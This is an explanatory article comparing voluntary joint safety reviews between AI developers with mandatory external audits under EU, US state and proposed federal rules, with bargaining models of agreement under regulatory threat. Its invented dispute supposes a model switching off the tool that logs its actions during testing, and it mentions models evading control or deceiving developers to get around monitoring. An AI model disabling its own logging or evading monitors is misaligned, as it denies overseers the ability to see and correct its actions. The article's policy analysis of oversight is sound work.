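# Voluntary joint safety review between AI developers and its relation to mandatory external audit

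## What a joint safety review is and how it differs from an audit

In a joint safety review, two or more companies that develop AI models agree to examine the safety of a model, and nobody has to act on the findings. The practice is new. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American rivals, tested each other's models in 2025, and few other cases exist. In an external audit, someone other than the developer also examines the model, but the auditor is an independent body rather than a competitor, and a law can force a company to allow the audit. Together, the two practices raise the practical question of when companies can settle a disagreement about safety among themselves, before a binding audit or a penalty applies.

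The models under review are frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model without changing, because the state of the art advances. In a joint review, the company that examines a model is the reviewing developer, and the company whose model it examines is the reviewed developer. When two companies examine each other's models, each has both roles.

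In an external audit, an independent body with access to non-public information assesses a developer's safety claims and practices. The version that Brundage and colleagues describe combines verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and the auditor then compares the results with a relevant standard. A rival developer with two weeks' access can do some evaluation but hardly any verification, because it can't inspect the records behind the claims. This kind of audit also covers information security, the company's internal use of AI and how managers decide that something is safe enough. It is meant to give outsiders grounds for confidence, whereas a joint review informs the two companies first and other people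 only if the companies choose.

Brundage and colleagues concede that auditing in the full sense they describe does not exist yet, although they count one review of an Anthropic risk report among the first to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels. They also advocate auditing, and several of them work for organisations that sell or perform assessments.

A mandatory audit is an external audit that a law or a regulator requires. External assessment is often voluntary, and according to the same paper, participation was voluntary across the field at the end of 2025. A joint review therefore differs from an audit in the examiner's independence, not in being voluntary.

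Safety disputes can arise in either a joint safety review or an audit. These are disagreements over whether a test result is sound, how large a risk is, or whether a remedy is enough.

### Four questions to ask of any review

Announcements about outside testing tend not to distinguish between who examines the model, what access the examiners get, who sees the findings, and whether anyone must act on them.

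The examiner may be a rival, a commercial partner, an independent evaluator or a government. A rival understands the technology and has its own tests, but it benefits if its competitor does badly. It may also be lenient if that competitor will examine its model next. A commercial partner, such as an investor that resells the model, wants the product to be safe but also wants it on sale. Independent evaluators have no competing model to sell, though the developers pick them. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes examined OpenAI's o1 before its release, according to *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary from NIST, the US standards agency. The institutes used "joint" to mean that the two governments worked together, and no second developer took part.

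Access varies even more. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only black-box access, meaning they could send a model inputs and read its outputs. At the other extreme, Anthropic announced an arrangement in October 2026 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Assessors with standing access like this are called embedded evaluators. OpenAI has signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. Depending on the evaluation, they may see material including source code, training data and model checkpoints (versions saved during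 training), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

It's hard to imagine a company opening its source code to a direct competitor. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said developers worried that even evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A joint review between competitors will probably stay much closer to black-box access, which limits what it can establish.

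An examiner can have good access to a developer while the public learns little of what it finds. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator, as Reuters reported. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those in the top tier, which includes METR, also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works in practice. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose these redactions. Readers therefore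 get METR's conclusions and a description of what is missing, but have to trust METR that the redacted evidence supports those conclusions.

None of these arrangements obliges the developer to follow the examiner's recommendations. A mandatory audit doesn't necessarily do that either, since a law can require a company to admit an auditor but leave it free to ignore the advice. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, treated the power to require audits and the power to compel action as separate. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), he suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments and independent audits, and also that the government have authority to block training or releases.

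### The main forms

Companies can examine one another, or pool what they know, in several ways. The simplest is to test a rival's model that is already on sale. Early access to an unreleased model is more useful, because the developer can still change it easily. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with other AI developers, proposed in July 2026 that rivals get a week or two with each new model.

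Exchanging incident information does not involve access to a model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out the terms. Members may share information about vulnerabilities (such as a way around a model's safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving their own tests or defences. The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to an authority about a specific event, usually required by law. Members do not give one another unreleased models, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes,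 and xAI is not a member.

In the strongest arrangement, two partners agree not to release a model until a joint board with representatives from both has approved it. Strictly speaking, this is more than a joint safety review, because the board's decision binds the developer. It still belongs with the other arrangements because the companies create the obligation themselves by contract and no regulator enforces it.

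| Form | Who examines | Access | Who sees the findings | Must anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | A rival or any other outsider | Roughly what customers get | The companies, and the public if they publish | No |
| Early access to unreleased models | Governments and independent evaluators so far; rivals in Musk's proposal | The model, for a limited period | The developer, and others as agreed | No |
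| Exchange of incident information | Each company, on its own systems | Reports only | Members of the scheme | No, but members must respect limits on use |
| Joint board with a right of approval | Representatives of the partners | Whatever the developer puts before the board | The board | Yes, under the contract |

### An invented dispute

Suppose one developer gives another ten days to review an unreleased model. The reviewing developer's staff ask the model to repair software on a simulated company network and run the task 60 times. In 9 runs (15%), the model switches off the tool that logs its actions, then finishes the job. The staff report this as dangerous behaviour.

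The developer under review disputes the test. Its engineers point out that the model was instructed to free up memory, that the logging tool was using most of it, and that the trial version lacked a monitor that customers will get. Such objections can be self-serving, but they can also be right. The version of o1 that the two government institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and NIST cautioned that a version better adapted to tools might perform better on many of the tests. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations.

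So the two companies rerun the test, after first agreeing on the model version, the exact instructions, the number of runs and who will read the transcripts. They drop the line about memory. This time the model switches off the log in 12 of 200 runs (6%). Both companies accept that figure, but they disagree about the remedy. The reviewed developer offers to add the monitor, which would cause a one-week delay. The reviewing developer wants the model retrained, which would take six weeks.

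The developers can then agree on a fix, publish their disagreement, or escalate the dispute to a body that can compel an audit, a remedy or a penalty. Under Musk's proposal, the government would act only if one company had flagged a problem that the other was not working to address.

The outcome of a joint safety review depends on each party's fallback, which is what it can expect if the talks fail. For the reviewed developer, the fallback includes the background threat, the chance that regulation, an audit or enforcement follows when the voluntary process breaks down. Suppose the developer sees a 25% chance of a compulsory audit that would delay its release by 12 weeks, for an expected delay of 3 weeks. If bad publicity would hurt it about as much as one more week of delay, its fallback is about as bad as a 4-week delay, and it prefers any remedy it considers less harmful than that.

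If talks break down, the reviewing developer's fallback is to publish, which would sour the relationship, and the model would quite possibly go on sale unrepaired. The reviewing developer still prefers that outcome to a fix of less than two weeks, which it considers cosmetic, but it would accept any more thorough fix. The settlement range is the set of remedies that every party prefers to its fallback, which here means fixes lasting two to four weeks. Neither opening offer falls inside this range, but three weeks of narrower retraining with the monitor added would.

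If the chance of a compulsory audit drops to 5%, the expected delay shrinks to 0.6 weeks, and the reviewed developer loses only 1.6 weeks in total without an agreement. No remedy then satisfies both developers if the reviewing developer still insists on two weeks. But it may settle for less, because its own position without an agreement is also worse when the authority is less likely to step in. A lower chance of an audit can therefore prevent an agreement or just weaken the remedy.

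Nobody can reliably quantify that threat. Axios reported that by early December 2026, eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight, the leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House and no new laws had followed. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as a way for big companies to impose costs on small ones. But California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. A developer weighing its fallback therefore has to consider lawsuits as well as new federal laws.

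### What "resolved" can mean

People may call the invented dispute resolved at different points. Some may mean that the companies agree on the facts, as they did when both accepted the 6%, even if the remedy is still open. Others may mean that the companies have accepted a remedy, which doesn't require agreement on the facts. The reviewed developer could retrain the model to keep the peace and still believe the test was unfair. People may also call the dispute resolved if the ten days run out, nobody publishes anything, and the matter drops, although silence alone settles neither the facts nor the remedy.

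Reviews often end in a mix of agreement and disagreement. In May, METR (2026) published a review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with that conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate. Its objections included the small sample in a staff survey and a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a negative one. METR would likely have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but information that emerged after the model's release persuaded it. It expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

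METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, left more questions unresolved. METR again thought the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither case was a joint review, because METR is an independent evaluator rather than a rival developer. Still, readers of either document can see exactly where METR and Anthropic disagree.

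Companies can often keep information out of a safety review's published findings. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually open about this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that pilot, and none of them had a right to approve the final report. But METR let each company withdraw at any point before the company cleared its non-public information for use, without the withdrawal being disclosed. Participants could also redact material about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. To protect its working relationships, METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Contracts can restrict publication more directly. One that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's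 consent.

Rivals have reasons to keep quiet about each other's problems. One is that the reviewer may be the one reviewed next time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less when they fear that candour will lead to a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. If that is right, the threat of these consequences makes a developer more willing to fix a problem but less willing to disclose it.

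When a review ends without publication, the silence is only weak evidence that the reviewers found nothing serious. Suppose that 30 of 100 reviews find a serious problem, and that 20 of those 30 go unpublished, along with all 70 clean ones. Of the 90 unpublished reviews, 20 found a serious problem, so hearing nothing should lower an outsider's estimate only from 30% to about 22%. That estimate also leaves out any problems the reviewers missed. The government institutes that tested o1 called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

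## When the law or a public pledge requires an outside audit

In the invented dispute, the reviewed developer estimated a 25% chance of a compulsory audit. For a real developer in December 2026, that chance depends mostly on where it does business. The European Commission has been able to compel an evaluation since August. An Illinois law will require large developers to hire an auditor every year starting in 2028. California and New York don't require audits. A bill in Congress would require them, and six companies have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors anyway.

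The table compares these rules on four points. The legal texts set out what an authority may do and what a company must do, but not how often the authority will act, and most of the rules have no track record yet. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI developers.

| Regime and its status | What triggers an outside examination | Who chooses and pays the examiner | Does a voluntary review count? | What follows a bad finding |
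|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 (enforceable since August 2026) | A decision by the EU's AI Office | The AI Office does the work, or the Commission appoints experts | As information | Requests to fix, restrict or withdraw the model, backed by fines |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026, audits from 2028) | The developer's size, then every year | The developer chooses and pays | As material for the auditor | Publication, and fines if the developer broke the Act or its own framework |
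| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nothing, since audits stay voluntary | The developer chooses and pays | It has no special status | No direct penalty, though courts may consider an audit |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 2027) | No audit duty | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | The developer's size | The largest developers hire a licensed IVO | Not in place of the IVO | Fines for violations, with stronger powers if a catastrophe is imminent |
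| White House accord (signed September 2026) | The company's own promise | The company chooses | The accord leaves this open | A board committee sees to repairs, with no new legal penalty |

### The European Union: talks first, then powers

The AI Act is the EU's general law on AI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of harm large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and three articles set out how it can proceed against a developer.

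Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the records that a developer has to keep, plus anything else it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of the request, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance, but only where the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model through an API, the interface that customers' software uses, or by other means, including source code. A company that refuses faces a fine. Lawfare's *How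 Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls this access the most significant part of the evaluation power. A developer could not expect the same access to a rival's model in a joint review.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may ask a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may ask a company to reduce a risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. A rival's alarming test results could prompt such an evaluation but couldn't replace it.

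Before any of these steps, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company, but the company has no right to insist on one. The articles set no length for a dialogue and don't suspend the Office's other powers during it. A dialogue held before a request for access covers the company's internal testing, safeguards and other measures to reduce systemic risk.

During a dialogue about remedies, a developer whose model carries systemic risk can volunteer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission may then issue a decision that makes them binding and declares that there are no further grounds for action. This ends the case without the Commission having to design the remedy itself.

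The invented dispute could end this way if the AI Office considered a model switching off its own log to be a systemic risk. The reviewed developer could offer the Office a compromise, narrower retraining plus a monitor, and the Commission could make it binding. But Article 93 gives the reviewing developer no part in that dialogue. If the Office accepted a one-week fix, a rival that had insisted on a two-week fix could do little about it.

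So far the Commission has relied on less formal talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page on its AI Act help site, it calls "technical compliance dialogues" a first tool of choice. It has held them since the obligations began to apply in August 2025, a year before it could enforce them, and it expects to continue or intensify them. Its formal powers, which include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, are for cases where the talks aren't enough. A cooperative developer may therefore never face a formal evaluation. But this rests on the Commission's account of its own intentions, and it has had the powers for only four months.

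None of the three articles creates a standing duty to hire an outside evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes outside evaluation under the AI Act as a recommendation rather than a requirement. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further for companies that choose to sign it, and the Commission says most of the relevant developers have. Signatories to the July 2025 version commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. A model is exempt if it is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the full assessment. A company is also exempt if it searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exemption could matter a good deal, since NPR puts the whole field at a few dozen organisations.

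### Illinois: an audit every year

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, requires some AI developers to hire an independent auditor once a year, even if nobody suspects a problem. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes Illinois as the only state with this requirement.

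The auditor checks compliance with what Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Act's framework requirements. A frontier AI framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control.

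The developer writes the framework, so it sets much of the standard for its own audit. Suppose its framework tolerated a model that switched off logging tools in up to 10% of test runs. The 6% in the invented dispute would then be acceptable, and even an auditor who thought 10% absurd would have to report that the company had followed its framework. A developer reviewing another's work, however, can say that the limit itself is wrong.

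The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary materials, unredacted. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises and restrict note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The audit provisions entitle the two state offices only to the redacted report, so officials, like readers of METR's Anthropic assessment, may have to take some conclusions on trust.

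Under the Illinois Act, a bad audit leads to a fine only indirectly. The attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes materially false statements about its risks or breaks its own framework. The Act doesn't oblige a developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or give anyone the power to stop a release because of the auditor's findings. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, whatever the developer's revenue. The EU's maximum is 3% of annual revenue, which is $15 million for a developer with $500 million in revenue and $1.5 billion for one with $50 billion.

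An annual audit can also make it harder for developers to reach a settlement. In the invented dispute, the reviewed developer would accept up to four weeks' delay, three of them to avoid a possible audit. If the audit happens every year regardless, an agreement no longer avoids it. The developer would then accept only one week's delay, to avoid bad publicity, while the reviewing developer wanted at least two weeks of repairs, so no settlement would suit both. This changes if a good repair improves the auditor's report, which gives the reviewed developer another reason to agree. An audit that follows only a failed review encourages settlement more directly, but it leaves every undisputed model unaudited.

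### California and New York: rules for auditors, but no audits

SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law in California on 9 September 2026, and neither requires a developer to undergo an audit. The text of SB 813 on the legislation tracker GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to work out how it will designate IVOs. It also explicitly allows developers to release models in the state without hiring one. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework".

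In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that a voluntary audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not decisive. The law has no such provision for a review by a rival developer, so either side would have to argue for the review's weight under the ordinary rules of evidence.

SB 813 also requires the agency to convene working groups on standards, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The companies could use these groups to agree in advance on questions that the companies in the invented dispute had to settle halfway through, such as how many runs make a fair test. The groups advise on methods but have no role in judging a particular model.

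AB 1405 regulates auditors. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may conduct a "covered" audit from 1 January 2029. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A rival developer that only tests how a model behaves probably falls outside this definition, but one that checks whether the other company is following its legally required framework might fall within it. The rival would then have to register and have no business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, which would be hard for a direct competitor.

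The wording could also matter for commercial partners. NPR reports that Anthropic has taken on embedded evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a deal to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. California's test explicitly covers business relationships, while Illinois rules out a "financial interest" without defining the term.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to plan for severe risks, as does SB 53, California's earlier law on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the RAISE Act does not require an independent audit. Akerman, another law firm, noted that neither state had a clear way to verify that developers follow their plans. A joint review might expose a developer that ignores its plan, but the rival reviewing it would seldom see the internal records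 needed to prove it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most far-reaching audit proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to two committees that day. It had not become law by early December.

The bill's requirements depend on a developer's size. "Large" developers would have more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months, according to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service. For "very large" developers, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. According to a summary by BillTrack50, another tracking service, large developers would undergo annual audits of compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also need continuous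 assessment by a licensed IVO.

The IVO would have a broader task than an Illinois auditor. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer couldn't pass by writing a lax framework and following it. In the invented dispute, the IVO could ask whether 6% was acceptable, which is closer to the question the two companies got stuck on.

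A developer would choose its IVO only from licensed organisations. The government could revoke a licence if an IVO made material misrepresentations or lost its independence. PolicyRisk notes that applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry. This requirement seems to rule out rival developers as IVOs.

It's less clear what would happen after a bad assessment. The section that requires incident reports also sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. But even Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has campaigned for IVOs and welcomed the bill, wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, not only when a catastrophe is imminent. An IVO might find a serious weakness well before the government could use its strongest powers.

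CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that OpenAI supported the bill's audit requirement without endorsing the rest of the bill. If a developer expects the law to require audits anyway, or would welcome having its rivals audited too, threatening it with an audit won't win many concessions in a joint review.

Other legislatures may follow. DLA Piper (2026) reports that a new Virginia law, SB 384, directs officials to study whether an IVO system would be feasible there.

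### The White House pledge

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine describes a two-page document, one page of which is signatures, that sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly on standards, which raises questions under competition law. The accord created no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

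Soon afterwards the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, analysed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" between the White House and leading AI companies. This is very probably the accord under another name. Neither Cato nor Infosecurity Magazine gives both titles, so the identification rests on the match between their descriptions. Both describe a recent, voluntary agreement between the companies and the White House, with four commitments that match in content and order, and neither mentions a second agreement.

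The pledge lets companies choose their auditor, which doesn't need a government license. Infosecurity Magazine's account mentions no minimum period of access, so a company could give its auditor four days and still claim to have kept the pledge. NPR gives the example of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, which agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its release and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

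Cato suggests that the pledge may still be enforceable, because publishing it could allow the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to punish a company that breaks it. The theory has a sound legal basis. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices. The agency has brought cases against Facebook and other companies for breaking their privacy promises.

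How well the theory works depends on the kind of breach. The FTC would have a plausible case against a signatory that advertises that an independent auditor checks its models but has never hired one. That claim is specific and about the present, anyone with access to the contracts can show that it is false, and a business customer might well have relied on it. The case is weaker if the company has only promised to hire an auditor and has not yet done so, because without a deadline it is hard to say when the promise was broken. A case over poor controls would be weaker still, because the companies promised "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks who would decide whether they are robust.

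Even a strong case might achieve little at first. A first case under Section 5 usually ends in an order to stop the deception, and large fines tend to follow only if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating a 2012 order. The FTC must also be willing to bring a case, and the president who signed the accord has said that AI companies should police themselves. A company that never signed has no promise to break, a gap that Cato raises about future developers.

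The FTC argument therefore gives a developer a reason not to lie about its audits, but much less reason to accept a costly repair. By the same reasoning, a company that falsely claims in public to submit its models to rivals for joint review could face a deception case, but one that acknowledges the review and rejects its findings hasn't deceived anyone.

Voluntary testing by governments before a release has a similar weakness. The American and British institutes that tested o1 had only the access OpenAI agreed to give. IAPP's *A view from DC* interpreted an executive order from June 2026 as a turn towards federal oversight of the most powerful models, at least where national security is concerned. Under the EU's Article 92, the examiner is also a public body or its experts, but the developer risks a fine if it keeps them out.

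### Where a joint review can delay, inform or replace an audit

A joint review can delay compulsory scrutiny only in the EU, and only if the AI Office agrees to wait. A developer might show the Office that a rival is already testing the model and ask for more time. The Office could treat this as part of a dialogue, or it could request access the same day. The Illinois deadline recurs every year, regardless of any joint review.

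Using a joint review to inform an audit is much easier, and the developers may not be able to prevent it. Under Article 91, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance, which could include the review's report. An Illinois auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary material. A contract between two developers can keep their findings from the public, but not necessarily from an auditor or regulator. Companies that understand this may write less down, as the Frontier Model Forum's warning about candour suggests.

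In Illinois, large developers must also publish how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. The Act doesn't define "third-party evaluators", so a developer could reasonably include a rival's review. A worrying result in such a review wouldn't usually count as a "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the state within 72 hours. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring could count if it materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if it happened in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

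None of the texts allows a joint review to replace an audit that the law requires. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if that rule requires equivalent incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in the Act. The White House accord imposes no legal requirements, so it almost certainly fails this test. It is also doubtful that a rival developer could serve as the auditor. The rival might avoid the ban on financial interests by owning no shares in the developer it examines, but it would still have to meet the Act's requirement for an independent audit under generally accepted auditing standards.

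The EU comes closest to letting a joint review replace an outside audit. The AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only where the information it has is insufficient, so a thorough joint review could help fill the gap and remove the need for an evaluation. Article 92 doesn't set that condition when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, so a joint review wouldn't rule out an evaluation in that case, and a rival's finding that a model is dangerous could make one more likely. Under the White House accord, a company might try to present a rival as its "independent external auditor or evaluator", and no regulator has the job of rejecting the claim.

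Developers can also make a joint review enforceable themselves. Illinois can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risk. A developer could promise in its framework to have a rival test every new model and to fix any problem both companies confirm. From 2028, breaking that promise could bring a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developer could still withdraw the promise by changing the framework, if it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

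## Models of voluntary agreement under the threat of regulation

In the invented dispute, the reviewed developer would accept a costly fix because it saw a 25% chance of a compulsory audit. Economists worked out the same logic for pollution in the 1990s, when many governments began signing agreements with industry instead of passing laws. Their models show the direction in which a change in the threat moves an agreement, and the assumptions that result depends on. They can't show how large the effect is for AI companies, because they were built for other industries and nobody has measured the equivalent costs and benefits in AI.

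The standard model comes from *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998). A regulator negotiates with one company over how much the company will cut its pollution. If they agree, the threat of a law goes away. If they don't, the legislature imposes a fixed standard with probability p, and otherwise the company carries on as before. Both sides know p, neither can change it, and the company keeps any promise it makes.

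The company accepts an agreement if it costs no more than the law would cost on average:

cost of the agreement ≤ p × cost of the mandate

The regulator wants the largest net benefit to society, which is the public benefit minus the company's costs. It accepts if

net benefit of the agreement ≥ p × net benefit of the mandate

An agreement may be cheaper than a law that gives the same protection, because the company can choose its own methods. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) showed that when a regulator deals with a single company, some agreement always makes both better off. The more likely a law is if they fail to agree, the more the company generally cuts its pollution under the agreement.

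### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and replaces pollution cuts with safety effort. Suppose a law would require a developer to make a safety effort level of 10. An effort level of *a* costs the developer *a*² under the law but 0.8*a*² under a voluntary scheme, and the public benefit is 20*a* in both cases. The law would therefore cost the developer 100 and produce a public benefit of 200, for a net benefit of 100.

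If the chance of a law is 50%, the developer's expected cost without an agreement is 50, so it accepts any effort a for which 0.8a² is at most 50. That means a² is at most 62.5, so a is at most about 7.9.

The regulator's expected net benefit without an agreement is also 50, so it accepts an agreement if 20a − 0.8a² is at least 50. The lower solution of 0.8a² − 20a + 50 = 0 is (20 − √240) / 1.6, or about 2.8. The upper solution is about 22, but the developer would accept no more than 7.9, so the settlement range runs from 2.8 to 7.9.

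| Chance of a mandate | Least effort the regulator accepts | Most effort the developer accepts | Effort with equal bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7.9 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.1 |

The threat of regulation sets the range of possible agreements, and bargaining power determines where in that range the agreement falls. With a 50% threat, the regulator gets 7.9 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but only 2.8 if the developer can. The last column uses the Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of bargaining between equally strong parties, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. A weak agreement is not proof of a weak threat, because the regulator may simply have had little bargaining power. A regulator with none gets 5.9 when the law is 90% likely, which is less than a strong one gets at 50%.

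Every level of voluntary effort in the range leaves the public better off than a 50% chance of a law. But a law that was certain to pass would bring a net benefit of 100, and voluntary effort would have to exceed about 6.9 to do better. The equal-power bargain of 5.4 brings a net benefit of only 85.

The best effort for society under the voluntary scheme is 12.5, where one more unit would cost as much as it is worth. In this example, the threat of a law requiring 10 can't get the developer there, since it would accept at most 11.2 even if the law were certain to pass. Segerson and Miceli found that a strong enough threat makes the best level possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the law instead required 12.5, the developer would voluntarily accept 12.5 once the chance of the law reached 80%.

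The example also shows why there is always something to agree on. Without an agreement, the developer faces an equal chance of an effort of 0 or 10. A certain effort of 5 gives the public the same expected benefit but costs the developer 20 instead of an expected 50. Most of this saving would arise even without flexible methods, because cost rises faster than effort, so a certain moderate effort costs less than a gamble on an extreme one.

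An agreement is no longer guaranteed when several companies are involved. Each would like the others to make the effort needed to prevent legislation, and Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

### Customers, courts and the shadow of the law

A developer that avoids a law can still lose customers or face lawsuits if its systems are unsafe. Segerson (1998), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Approaches To Food Safety*, added both risks to the analysis of voluntary safety measures. In her model, a food company either adopts a given safety standard now or waits to see whether the government imposes the same one, and nobody negotiates over the level of safety.

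Suppose that a monitor for an AI model costs a developer $4 million if the developer chooses the design and $5 million if a law prescribes it. The monitor cuts the chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%, and an incident would cost the developer $50 million in damages and lost sales. Acting voluntarily earns goodwill worth $0.5 million. The expected cost of volunteering is 4 + 2 − 0.5, or $5.5 million. The expected cost of waiting is $5 million if no law comes and $7 million if one does. The developer therefore volunteers if the chance of a law is at least 25%.

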